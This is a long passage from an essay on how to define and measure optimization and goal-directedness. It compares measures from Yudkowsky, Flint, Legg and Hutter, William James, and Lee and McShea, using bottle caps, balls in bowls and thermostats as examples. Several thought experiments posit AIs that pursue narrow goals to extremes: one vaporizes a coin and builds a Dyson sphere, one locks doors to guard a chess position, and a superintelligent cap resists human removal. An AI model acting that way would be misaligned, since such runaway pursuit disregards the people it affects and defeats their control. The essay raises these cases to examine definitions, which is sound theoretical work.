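A threshold can also exclude systems that clearly optimize. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects a star's energy, to power an endless search for any sign that someone tricked it and the coin still exists. Without the AI, the coin would fail to come up heads slightly more than half the time, because it might land on its edge or nobody might toss it. The AI therefore scores slightly less than one bit, however much it does. A threshold low enough to include the AI would also include the cap, the bowl and the thermostat, using any of the figures in the table, and even an ordinary coin that happens to land tails.

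Yudkowsky also suggests scoring plans instead of outcomes, which might help here. A plan's score depends on the share of all possible plans that have at least as high an expected value. If only one plan in a million made the AI at least as certain of avoiding heads, its plan would score 20 bits. Calculating the score requires numerical values for the outcomes, the probable results of each plan and a list of the alternative plans.

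One can compare a bottle cap with other objects in much the same way, even though it doesn't plan. In the previous section, ten of 1,000 pieces of plastic sealed the bottle, so choosing one of those ten counts as 6.6 bits. Yudkowsky calls a Toyota Corolla "optimized" in this sense, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a car, and its designers had to find one of them. The bits therefore reflect the designers' work, and at most they show that the car or the cap came from an optimizer.

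A high score can be misleading even as evidence that there is an optimizer somewhere. One commenter compared it to the well-known statistical mistake of looking only at how improbable a result would be if nothing special were going on. Suppose we know that any optimizer in a certain situation would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome has a default probability of only 1/1,024, but it is evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done much better. No threshold in bits can account for this without assumptions about what optimizers in that situation usually achieve.

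### Optimization power and effort

The coin-toss AI does a lot of work to score one bit, but a task can also score many bits with very little work. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a nice-sounding song. The first task scores 9,999,999 bits and takes a few lines of code. The second is much harder but scores fewer bits, because it has far more solutions.

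Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a human immediately thinks of a short program that solves it. Someone who couldn't see the pattern and could only submit guesses to a yes-or-no tester would find it harder than the song. He regards optimization power as a primitive notion, and thinks human ideas of what is impressive have to be built on it by adding facts about which solutions humans find obvious. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, did their work once, while the program has to optimize anew in every game.

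Yudkowsky gave much the same answer to a commenter who thought that finding the highest peak in a mountain range takes a more powerful optimizer than climbing a single hill, even if both targets are equally small. The single hill is the bowl turned upside down. In a tray with ten dips of different depths, a slowly released ball would settle in whichever dip it started in. A system that compared all ten dips and moved the ball to the deepest would do something the tray can't, but it would get the same 7.6 bits as the bowl if there were 200 cells in each case. Yudkowsky considers this difference a matter of effort, which depends on the searcher, whereas his measure concerns only the size of the target.

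This makes the measure more coherent but no more useful for deciding what is an optimizer. The tray and the system that compares dips differ partly in how they arrive at their results, and optimization power is defined to exclude that difference.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. By this standard he calls evolution stupid, because human engineers use vastly less time and material. A commenter objected that, without this division, the best algorithm would usually be an exhaustive search, which tries everything. Stuart Armstrong disagreed in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), arguing that the undivided measure already accounts for resource use implicitly, because a system that spends all its time calculating never achieves anything.

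Dividing by the resources used makes the results for the three systems worse. A 50-gram ball released 5 centimetres above the bottom of the bowl loses about 0.025 joules, which gives roughly 300 bits per joule. On a day when the heater runs half the time, it uses 3.6 million joules an hour to maintain the thermostat's 5 bits, or about a millionth of a bit per joule. The cap uses no energy once it is on the bottle, so its efficiency is infinite.

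Energy may be the wrong resource to count, but the measure doesn't specify another. *Robust Constraint* objects that the measure requires a single scale for all resources. Yudkowsky's alternative is to measure how much earlier thinking it took to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. This counts the designer's work on the bottle cap, but finds nothing to count for a natural hollow in a rock that gathers balls, since no thinking went into making it.

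## Requiring that many starting states lead to few end states

The capped bottle gets an enormous score in bits even though its water stays in place. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* instead defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, and that keeps moving towards the same targets when disturbed along the way.

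### Flint's definition and the square-root program

The system must be physically closed and include both whatever does the optimizing and whatever is being optimized. Flint imagines a sealed chamber that contains builders, food, a power source, materials and a blueprint. If nobody interferes, the materials tend to end up as a house that matches the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the builders rebuild them the next day.

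The target set can contain many states. A tree that loses a branch still grows to full size, but it ends up in a different final state. Flint isn't consistent about how much larger the basin of attraction must be than the target set. His formal definition requires only that it be larger, but in his looser statements he calls the target set small.

His model case is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It looks for the lowest value of (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program moves its guess a little way downhill:

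new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

At the first guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. Close to the answer, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error, so the error halves roughly every 43 steps. The program stops once the slope is smaller in magnitude than a hundred-millionth.

Suppose the guess has reached 1.41 when someone overwrites it with 3. The next guess is 2.916, and later guesses fall back to √2. Flint finds this remarkable because most software can't recover from such interference. If someone overwrote a variable that a web server was using, the server would probably crash or return the wrong page.

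Flint puts every number the computer can represent into the basin, which is too broad for this program. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, and a guess of 0 stays at 0 because the slope there is zero. A guess of 100 is followed by about −3,900, and later guesses are even further from √2. But almost any guess between 0 and 15.8 ends up in an interval around √2 about a billionth wide, so the program still meets the definition.

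### Verdicts on the three systems, a billiard table and a satellite

The capped bottle fails this requirement because its target set is the same as its basin of attraction. Flint compares it to a rock on a beach, whose molecules stay bound together but do not gather from anywhere. He adds that escaped water doesn't return, but says this is the same point, because if the water did return, the basin would be larger than the target set.

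A ball in a bowl meets the requirement that many starting states lead to few end states. A thermostat also meets it, but only when considered together with the room, the heater and the outside air, because a thermostat on a shop shelf doesn't bring anything about.

A room without a thermostat also meets this requirement as long as the weather doesn't change, because a heater at constant power brings the room to the same final temperature from any starting temperature. With a 1,000-watt heater and 10 °C outside, the final temperature is exactly 20 °C, and air that starts at 5 °C reaches about 14.5 °C in ten minutes. Opening a window for a while delays the warming but doesn't change the final temperature.

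Flint's own examples of systems that fail his definition are a billiard table and a satellite. Moving one ball while several are rolling changes where they all stop, so he sees no target set that they reach despite disturbances. But losing a branch changes the final shape of his tree too. The table fails only if the target is one particular arrangement of the balls. If the target set is every arrangement in which all the balls lie still, they reach it from any positions and speeds, even if one is moved along the way. That set is also tiny compared with the basin because every ball must have zero velocity.

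A satellite that gets a push moves into a new orbit, and nothing brings it back. Yet later in the essay, Flint gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into from nearby states, which would make the orbit a target set. His earlier verdict is right, because a satellite in a neighbouring orbit stays there instead of settling into the original one.

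One critic of the essay noted that drag slows real satellites down, so they tend towards becoming burnt debris on the ground, much as a ball tends towards the bottom of a valley. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course returns to its orbit instead. Drag is part of the optimizing system and the thrusters are a disturbance if the target is the debris, but these roles are reversed if the target is the orbit.

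### Why Flint doesn't look for the optimizer

Flint thinks that questions of the form "is X an optimizer?" don't always have an answer. His example is a tree in a closed region 100 metres on each side. The tree grows from a seed to full size and sprouts a new trunk if someone cuts it down. Natural selection may explain how such a seed came to exist, but it isn't part of the region. The tree's DNA is, but nearly every cell has a copy, and damage to a few copies would hardly affect growth. DNA also does nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree's means of collecting water and energy. Flint concludes that the tree doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part being optimized.

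He took this approach partly from Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on embedded agency, which examines the contradictions that arise when a theory separates an agent from the world even though both are made of the same matter. For the same reason, he refuses to say whether the liver is an optimizer.

A commenter suggested a way to extend the definition from whole systems to their parts. An object solves a task if adding it to its surroundings creates an optimizing system with the right target set. By this test, a bowl solves the task of gathering a ball, and a thermostat solves the task of keeping a room at 20 °C. The cap solves no task, because the capped bottle is not an optimizing system. But the test still has the liver problem, since giving a liver to someone who lacks one creates a system that tends towards a higher bank balance.

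Another commenter considered defining the optimizer as the part of a system that small changes can break. A robot will still move a vase to the right place if someone shifts the vase, but not if someone cuts the robot's wires. The commenter then realized that a well-designed AI should keep working when one of its servers fails or some of its data is corrupted, so by this definition it would look less like an optimizer the better it was built.

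### Holding a state and converging on it

Flint excludes the cap because it holds a state without bringing it about. A stopper keeps in the water that is already in a bottle, so it fails the requirement for the same reason. A funnel 20 centimetres wide, placed on a neck 2 centimetres wide, catches drops across an area 100 times that of the neck and leads them all into the bottle. If someone flicks a drop sideways on the slope, it still runs in. The bottle with the funnel therefore meets the requirement, even though neither the funnel nor the stopper seems to be optimizing anything.

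The critic who discussed satellites imagined a bottle cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, every molecule would eventually hit the cap and end up in the bottle. (The cap would need a source of energy to avoid breaking the second law of thermodynamics.) In the discussion, Flint agreed that a similar system, a container built to evaporate water from anywhere inside it and condense it in the middle, would be an optimizing system. He added that it has nothing resembling agency.

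Evaporation can make even an ordinary capped bottle converge. In a half-full one-litre bottle of water at 20 °C, the air ends up holding about 9 milligrams of vapour, because water evaporates if the air starts out dry and vapour condenses if there is too much. If the bottle is warmed for an hour, the amount changes but returns to the same level after the bottle cools. Without the cap, the vapour would escape and the bottle would eventually dry out. If the state is the amount of vapour, the capped bottle therefore meets the requirement for much the same reason as a ball in a bowl. Another commenter pointed out that the plastic cap also springs back to its original shape after a squeeze.

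The same requirement excludes some systems that clearly should count as optimizers. One commenter imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which doesn't care what happens once the position has been disturbed. Such an AI might lock the door, reinforce the table and chase away the cat. But it would not put back a fallen piece, so its target set and its basin both contain just one chess position, and it fails the requirement for the same reason as the cap. The commenter proposed dropping the requirement that the basin be larger than the target set, but then the cap and the rock on the beach would count as optimizers along with the AI.

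### How the choice of states changes the verdict

A commenter pointed out that we can also enlarge the basin by adding any number of dummy variables to the description of a system and stipulating that they always return to zero. Ten variables with two values each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If we add them to the description of the capped bottle, each arrangement of water in the basin becomes 1,024 states, while the target set stays the same size because all ten variables must be zero there. The basin is now 1,024 times as large as the target set, so the bottle cap meets the requirement.

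Such variables can be physical. Ten spring-loaded buttons glued to the bottle would also make many starting states lead to few end states, because each button pops back up after someone presses it. The buttons would not change how the cap holds the water.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* ran into a similar problem when it applied Flint's definition to small examples. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The post originally counted an empty board as an optimizing system, because a few stray live cells often die out and leave the board empty. Its authors then noticed that the same argument applies to every finite pattern. For example, a square of four live cells never changes, and if we add a single live cell far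 away, that cell dies at the next step and leaves just the square. They found this result uninteresting and revised the post.

Other systems meet this requirement without any additions to their description. One commenter's example is a metal bar that is hot at one end. Its possible temperature patterns form a huge basin, and the uniform ones form a small target set. In an insulated iron bar 10 centimetres long, the temperature difference between the ends halves about every 30 seconds. The bar is also harder to break than an AI, because it still evens out its temperature after losing a tiny piece, whereas losing a tiny piece of its computer could disable the AI completely.

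A different commenter passed on a question from the researcher Ramana Kumar, who asked whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy makes the galaxy a system that optimizes for having a really big black hole there. Stars at a safe distance keep orbiting, so the basin doesn't include every star's present path. But matter that comes close enough from any side falls in and never comes out, even if it gets a small push. For this matter, at least, the galaxy meets the definition.

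Describing systems in full detail creates the opposite problem. Flint wants to analyze complete physical systems, and for a computer he takes the states to be arrangements of its atoms. A commenter objected that no closed physical system would then meet the definition, because entropy increases and so the target set can't be smaller than the basin. Even when a mushroom grows from spores in a sealed box of earth and air, the contents of the box end up with more possible arrangements of atoms than they had at the start.

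The ball in the previous section lost 0.025 joules to friction. At room temperature, that much heat multiplies the number of possible arrangements of the atoms by about 2 to the power of 9 × 10¹⁸. Flint counts arrangements this way for the universe as a whole. He considers it at most an extremely weak optimizing system because nearly all its possible arrangements are already close to maximum disorder. By the same count, the ball would be an extremely weak optimizing system too, because nearly all the arrangements available to the ball, the bowl and the air have the ball at the bottom. The ball easily meets the requirement only if we describe it by its position and velocity and ignore the heat.

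The definition also needs a way to compare the sizes of the two sets. A commenter asked whether a system would still qualify if its target set had only one state fewer than the whole state space, and suggested measuring strength by the ratio of the sizes. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives the strength in bits, so the ten buttons would score 10 bits. Like optimization power, this score would depend on how finely we divide up the states.

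### Optimizers with nothing to converge

One commenter's main objection was that the definition requires time. It needs a starting state and an end state, but some optimization algorithms compute the answer directly. To minimize (x − 3)² + 2, for instance, a program can take the formula for the slope, 2x − 6, set it to zero and solve for x, which gives 3. The program never improves a guess along the way, so there is no intermediate guess to overwrite. It finds the best value as reliably as gradient descent does, so it seems it should count as an optimization algorithm too.

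The program might still qualify if we take the state of the whole computer as the starting point, since running the program changes the computer's memory. The objector answered that the states before the run may not overlap with the target states at all, whereas Flint treats the target set as part of the basin. We can get around this by including starting states in which the correct answer is already in memory. The memory cell for the answer could then hold anything at the start and would always hold 3 at the end.

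But that would count far too many programs as optimizers. A commenter mentioned a program that only sets a variable to zero over and over. A 64-bit variable can start with any of about 18 billion billion values, and it always ends up at zero. If something else overwrites it, the program sets it back to zero. A program that kept writing down 1.41421356 would look much like Flint's square-root program from outside, though it never compares one guess with another.

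Some goals have no set of target states. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster at any speed, so no particular speed achieves the goal. Flint similarly described the target of a person who wants to make money as a continuous gradient, because a bank balance has no upper limit.

### Proposed changes to the definition

A later review of *The ground of optimization* calls the clause about perturbations redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system within the basin, the system must still move towards the target set, by the definition of a basin. Without the clause, the paper's definition describes what mathematicians already call an attractor. The reviewer is right about a single push, but a ball nudged every half second can stay in the bowl and never come to rest. The clause is therefore redundant unless it requires the system to cope with continuing interference,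 in which case it needs to specify how much.

The reviewer would also rather score every state with a utility function than divide states into good and bad ones. Others suggested this too. One of them noted that Flint doesn't say what it means to move *towards* a target set without reaching it. That requires a way to tell which states are closer, and once we have ranked all the states, singling out some of them as targets may not help.

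If the definition uses a utility function, the system has to tend towards higher scores despite disturbances. The traveller, who never arrives but keeps gaining speed, then meets the definition. So does the ball, because the score can be the negative of its energy, which rises through friction until the ball stops. Mathematicians call a quantity that falls along every path towards a resting state a Lyapunov function, and under fairly general conditions they can prove that every stable resting state with a basin has one. The metal bar and the constantly heated room therefore also meet the definition. The chess AI meets it only if a score that stays high without rising is also accepted, but then the bottle cap meets it too.

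The commenter who invented the dummy variables proposed choosing the simplest adequate state space. This would remove the ten variables, since they lengthen the description and explain nothing about the water. But simplicity again depends on the language. The commenter hoped for something like the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, under which the lengths of the shortest programs in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but thought this might be impossible. The ball would pass even with the simplest state space, because two numbers are enough to describe its motion.

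Another commenter thought that the hard part of applying the definition is deciding whether a target set forms a natural class. What seems natural to observers depends on what they have seen before. "All the balls are at rest" may seem natural to a physicist and pointless to a billiards player.

The reviewer's main objection is that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer thinks an agent must be able to steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which world it is in. Without this condition, a theory of dangerous optimization would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, although they need very different solutions. Requiring learning would exclude the cap, the ball and an ordinary thermostat. It would also exclude the square-root program, so the requirement is better suited to defining agents than optimization.

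*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses a similar account by Francis Heylighen, who proposed in 2023 that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin of attraction. Heylighen restricts the account to systems far from equilibrium, which need a continuing flow of energy to stay as they are. This restriction excludes a ball at rest in a bowl, but it includes both the room with the thermostat and the same room with a heater that never switches off.

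The restriction also excludes Lenia, a family of simulated worlds related to the Game of Life, in which patterns can move like small creatures. These patterns meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness, but Lenia has no obvious energy variable. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* therefore suggests that a measure might rely only on how a system moves through its states, using properties such as the number of dimensions of its attractor and the shape of the basin near its edge. It is not yet known whether this would be enough.

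## Counting the disturbances a system can overcome

The AI that guards a chess position fails Flint's requirement because it never gathers the pieces from elsewhere to set up the position. But it can preserve the position despite a cat, a draught or a wobbly table, none of which an unguarded board can withstand. This suggests measuring optimization by how many kinds of disturbance a system can overcome and how large they can be. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls this robustness. He measures it by the number of dimensions along which one can disturb a system without changing where it tends to go, and by how far one can disturb it along each. For example, a self-driving car may still reach its destination after someone moves it to another part of the road, but not after someone alters the memory that holds its critical code.

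### A ball with a robot and a cap with arms

Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target and the possible starting positions are the same in both cases. The ball alone recovers from changes in its position or speed, but it may stop if someone builds a barrier across the slope. The robot would move it over the barrier. Flint imagines a sequence of systems between these two, each able to overcome slightly more disturbances than the one before, and concludes that optimization is a matter of degree.

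A commenter on Filan's 2018 argument applied the same idea to the bottle cap by imagining a superintelligent cap that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has arms and the means to manufacture things. Humans could not expect to get it off. An ordinary cap stays on if nobody unscrews it, but the superintelligent cap also stays on in many other circumstances, including when opponents are trying to remove it. The commenter used this difference to distinguish an optimizer from an ordinary cap.

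Breadth therefore gives the expected answer for the superintelligent cap and the chess AI, although both only maintain an existing state. But these comparisons are easy because each is between an object and a more intelligent version of itself. Someone replying to the commenter asked how to count and weight circumstances in general, since it isn't hard to think of contexts in which a boulder outperforms a person.

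### Three ways of counting

Flint's dimensions look like the natural unit. In the first section's equation for the ball, five numbers can change: its position, its velocity, its mass, the friction and the strength of the pull towards the middle. The ball still comes to rest at the lowest point after a change in any of them, as long as the last three stay positive and the ball stays inside the bowl. The equation for the heated room has six such numbers, counting the position of the switch, and the thermostat can overcome changes in all of them, within limits. By this count, the thermostat overcomes one more kind of change than the ball. But the equation for the ball covers motion along only one horizontal line. A real bowl has two horizontal directions, which adds another position and another velocity and raises the ball's count to seven, one more than the thermostat's.

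If we count separate events instead of dimensions, the result depends on how often each event occurs. A thick steel cap survives hammer blows, boiling water and a fall from a roof, any of which could ruin a robot. A single wrong bit in the robot's memory can disable it, and Flint accepts that adding the robot creates many new ways for a microscopic change to break the system. A robot that merely stops working usually does little harm, because the ball still rolls downhill without it. A change that reverses the sign of a calculation is worse, because the robot then works to put the ball at the highest point.

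Suppose we disturb the ball 1,000 times. We push it 900 times, block it with a barrier 90 times, and reverse the robot's goal, if there is a robot, 10 times. The ball alone reaches the bottom 910 times, and the ball with the robot 990 times. With 10 barriers and 90 reversals instead, the two results are swapped. The definition doesn't specify which mixture to use.

The example of the superintelligent cap suggests a third way of counting. An opponent looks for whatever disturbance will work, so we could rate each system by the smallest disturbance that defeats it. It takes roughly a joule to unscrew a plastic cap and 0.025 joules to lift a 50-gram ball over a rim 5 centimetres high. A typical memory cell in a computer, such as the robot's, stores a bit with about a hundredth of a trillionth of a joule. By this standard, the cap is the most robust of the three systems and the robot is by far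 the least.

That result seems unfair to the robot, because an opponent would have to know which bit to change. Eight gigabytes of memory contain about 64 billion bits. If a thousand of them are critical, a stray particle that flips a random bit has a one in 64 million chance of hitting a critical one. So the measure would also have to specify how much the opponent knows.

There is a well-known proposal for weighting circumstances in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They regard intelligence as a very general ability that affects many kinds of performance, so their score adds up an agent's results across all the environments that a computer could simulate:

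score = Σ 2^(−K) V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Since each environment sets its own rewards, the agent also has to be good at pursuing many different goals, whereas the superintelligent cap has only one.

We could still apply the weights to disturbances. A disturbance that takes 3 bits to describe would have a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. Simple events such as a fall would then dominate the score, and a steel cap survives those. An ingenious plan for stealing the cap takes much longer to describe, so it would add almost nothing to the score, though it is the sort of disturbance that distinguishes the superintelligent cap from the steel one.

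### Romeo and the iron filings

An older test avoids the counting by considering only one kind of disturbance. The psychologist William James described it in 1890 in *The Principles of Psychology*, in a passage quoted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when he can, but if there is a wall between them, he soon climbs it or finds another way.

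James makes the same contrast under water. Air bubbles that rise into an upside-down jar stay there, although they would escape if they moved down a little and under the rim. A frog in the same position searches until it finds that route. "Again the fixed end, the varying means!" James writes. The test is whether a system can move away from its goal in order to reach it.

An animal needs surprisingly little of its brain to pass this test. James reports that after the physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed frogs' cerebral hemispheres, the frogs would often still go back down and come out under the rim.

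The bottle cap fails because it doesn't move. If sand gets into the thread and water seeps out, the cap will keep leaking, whereas a person could open the bottle, wipe the thread and close it again, accepting a moment with no seal to get a better one.

Whether the ball reaches the bottom depends on its speed. Suppose the side of the bowl has a dip 2 centimetres above the bottom, followed by a ridge whose crest is at 3 centimetres. A ball that starts from rest at 2.5 centimetres settles in the dip, like the filings against the card. A ball that starts at 5 centimetres climbs the ridge and continues to the bottom, if friction takes less than two-fifths of its energy on the way. It moves away from its goal before reaching it, but it would have climbed the ridge in the same way if there had been a hole on the other side. Romeo would not climb the wall if Juliet were somewhere else, so a fair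 test has to involve changing what lies behind the obstacle and checking whether the detour changes too.

An ordinary thermostat fails, because its only response to a cold room is to turn on the heater. Many heat pumps do better. When ice forms on the outdoor part in cold, damp weather, they run in reverse for a few minutes, taking heat from the house to melt it. This cools the room slightly so that it can get warmer later. But the controls follow a fixed rule, and an engineer worked out that the temporary cooling would be worthwhile.

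Filan considers gradient ascent a clear case of an optimization algorithm, but the test excludes it too, because on a landscape with two hills it stops at the top of the one it started on, even if the other is higher. James wanted a criterion for the presence of mind, and his test serves that purpose better than it defines optimization.

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, turned the obstacle test into a number. They adopted James's idea of intelligence as competence in reaching goals despite barriers, and looked for it in short programs that put numbers in order. In their versions no central program moves the numbers. Each one follows its own rule, such as changing places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger. Some numbers are "frozen" and don't move when the rule requires it, which makes them obstacles. The researchers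 recorded the percentage of numbers that were in the right order and calculated what they call delayed gratification:

D = (rise − fall) / fall

The fall is the drop in that percentage from its last peak, and the rise is the gain that follows. Zhang and colleagues found that the arrays could temporarily lower this percentage to get around a frozen number, although nobody had written this ability into the rules.

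Such a detour need not be caused by an obstacle. A number in a list counts as in order here if it is first or is larger than the number on its left. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, three of the four numbers, or 75%, are in order. Swapping 4 and 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, with only 50% in order. Two more swaps give 1, 2, 4, 3, with 75%, and then 1, 2, 3, 4, with 100%. The percentage fell by 25 points and then rose by 50, so D is 1, even though none of the numbers was frozen.

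Whether the list moved away from its goal depends on how we measure the distance. If we count every pair in the wrong order, including pairs that aren't neighbours, the total goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 and there is no detour. The ball on the ridge climbs 1 centimetre and then drops 3, which gives it a D of 2, an even better score than the list's.

### Persistence and plasticity as numbers

Lee and McShea chose to measure how directly a system approaches its goal. They split its movement into many small moves, count those that bring it closer, and correct for chance. Persistence is

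P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves, G is the number of moves towards the goal, and R is the probability that a randomly moving object would make such a move in the same place. On an open line R is 1/2, so an object that always moves towards its goal scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Plasticity is

Q = 1/S

where S shows how much longer the path becomes, on average, for each additional unit of starting distance. If everything travels straight to the goal, S and Q are both 1. If each additional centimetre of distance adds two centimetres to the path, Q is 1/2.

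Lee and McShea first studied the bacterium *E. coli* in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. These bacteria swim straight, tumble into a random new direction and swim on, with longer runs when the concentration is rising. In one stretch of the channel, 14,329 of 27,560 half-second moves (52%) led towards the higher concentration, which gives a persistence of 0.04. Most other stretches gave similar values. To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea arbitrarily chose a line across the channel as the goal and got 0.714, while a different line gave 0.502.

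The second subject was a person who used one finger to search for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The person moved the finger along the lines of a grid and repeated the search 40 times with the source in different places. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about 30 centimetres. It was highest within about 10 centimetres of the source, where the person could usually feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.176, because each additional unit of distance added nearly six steps to the search.

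Lee and McShea did not measure a ball in a bowl, but we can work out its score. If friction is strong enough (c² at least 4mk in the first section's equation), as it might be in a bowl of syrup, a ball released from rest creeps to the bottom without overshooting. If it moves along a single line, every move is towards the goal and the path is as long as the starting distance, so the ball gets a perfect score on both measures.

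| System | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | About 0.04 | 0.714 or 0.502 |
| Person seeking heat | 0.08 to 0.47 | 0.176 |
| Ball with heavy friction (illustration) | 1 | 1 |
| Ball with light friction (illustration) | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The last row describes the 50-gram ball from the first section, with c at 0.02 kilograms per second, swinging back and forth once a second until it rests. About 51% of its moves are towards the bottom, and its path is about 20 times as long as its starting distance from the bottom. The syrup only slows the ball down, but it makes the ball look far more goal-directed. If we stop counting when the ball first reaches the lowest point, as Lee and McShea do in their simplest example, even the ball with light friction scores 1 on both measures.

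A room that warms steadily to its set point also scores 1 and 1 until it gets there. The bottle cap has no score because water already in the bottle has no distance to cover, and plasticity requires a variety of starting distances.

One could try to exclude the ball through R, which is meant to remove influences unrelated to the goal. Lee and McShea's example is the edge of a dish, which turns bacteria back towards the food in the middle whether or not the food attracts them. If we treat the slope of the bowl as such an influence, the ball can only move towards the bottom, so R is 1 and persistence is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. If we treat the slope as the counterpart of the chemical gradient, R is 1/2 and persistence is 1. Lee and McShea write that the necessary corrections depend on what the measurer is interested in, so the formula doesn't determine which treatment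 to use.

The measures were designed for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and were never intended to decide whether a system is. The paper sets no cut-off and warns against comparing even the bacterium's score with the person's, because the two experiments were so different. The ball's perfect score is no objection to using the measures in biology, but it means that we can't turn them into a definition by adding a threshold.

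The scores also conflict with the obstacle test. Suppose Romeo takes 20 steps to reach Juliet, and 6 of them lead away from her to get around a wall. With R at 1/2, his persistence is 0.4. Filings that fly straight at the magnet and stop against the card have a persistence of 1. If R were set to zero where the wall blocks every step towards Juliet, his steps away from her would score zero instead of a negative number, so the detour that impressed James would still add nothing to his score.

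### Accepting the ball as a weak optimizer

Instead of trying to exclude the ball, one could count it as a weak or boring case of optimization, as Flint and the Dovetail research group do. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail reserves the word "agents" for a more interesting class of optimizers. Altair argues that, because agents are one type of optimizer, it should help to agree on the wider concept first, even if it includes balls rolling into basins. Lee and McShea likewise think that goal-directedness comes in degrees, as it seems to in sunflowers that follow the sun and moths that fly towards a light.

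If optimization comes in degrees, nobody has to say exactly where between the ball and the robot it begins. But calling the ball a *weak* case requires a scale, and the ball does well on several. It scored more bits than the thermostat in the calculation of optimization power, and in syrup it gets the highest possible score for persistence and plasticity. It is weak if we give enough weight to overcoming barriers and clever opponents, which is reasonable but already favours intelligent systems.

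A concept that applies to nearly everything can still be useful, though the philosopher Ernest Nagel objected to similarly broad accounts of purpose on that ground. Everything has a temperature, but temperature is worth measuring because different thermometers rank objects in the same order. The measures of optimization rank the cap, the ball and the thermostat differently. In Lee and McShea's results, the bacterium had the lower persistence but the higher plasticity, which suggests a reason. If goal-directedness has several partly independent components, as they argue, there may be no single scale on which to place the ball.

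Dovetail's approach also shifts much of the difficulty to defining "agent". In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair proposes a link between breadth and agency. He suspects that a process can optimize successfully in a wide range of worlds only if it builds a model of its world and chooses its actions accordingly, and he lists proving this as an open problem.

Part of the idea is easy to prove. Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds and each requires a different action. A system that always does the same thing succeeds in at most one of them. To succeed in all eight, a system needs three bits of information about which world it is in, and it has to act on that information. This explains why the steel cap's toughness is unimpressive. Hammer blows and boiling water are different disturbances, but the cap can withstand both by staying as it is.

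The ball is harder to dismiss because its behaviour also varies with its situation. It rolls left if it starts on the right and right if it starts on the left, yet nobody would say that it has a model of the bowl. To infer a model from varied behaviour, a proof would need worlds with obstacles, where following the local slope isn't enough. Gradient ascent fails in those worlds too. Dovetail can still call gradient ascent an optimizer without calling it an agent, but breadth of this kind could then at best define agents, not optimizers in general.

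Daniel C writes in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025) that optimization typically consists of an agent causing its environment to have a convergent attractor. A skilled chess player, for example, steers many different positions towards checkmate. A natural hollow that gathers balls would not qualify, because no agent caused the attractor. Daniel C doesn't define "agent", so the account leaves open whether a thermostat is one.

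Daniel C describes how an agent can reduce the disorder of one part of the world when the laws of physics don't allow total disorder to fall. It can release waste heat into the surroundings, take measurements and fill its own memory with the results, or use information it already has. As an example of the last, suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a robot's memory holds a correct record of its position. The robot can flip the switch if the record is "up" and leave it alone if the record is "down". The switch always ends up down, and the robot's memory is no more disordered than before.

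The ball in the bowl loses energy to friction, so it resembles an agent that releases waste heat. It neither has nor needs a record of where it started. The robot with the switch does need its record, but an observer who saw only that the switch always ended up down could not tell whether the robot had used a record or a spring had pulled the switch down.

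## Requiring independent forces: the marble in a bowl in the philosophy of purpose

The marble in a bowl was already a problem for philosophers and scientists who wanted to define purpose. In the 1940s, engineers were building machines that seemed to pursue goals, such as homing torpedoes. Several theorists tried to explain what such a machine has in common with a hunting animal without assuming that either has a mind. Their explanations relied on plasticity and persistence, which a marble in a bowl also has.

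### Purpose without minds

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, to war work. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. With Arturo Rosenblueth, they then turned to behaviour in general. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object by comparing its inputs with its outputs, leaving aside its internal structure.

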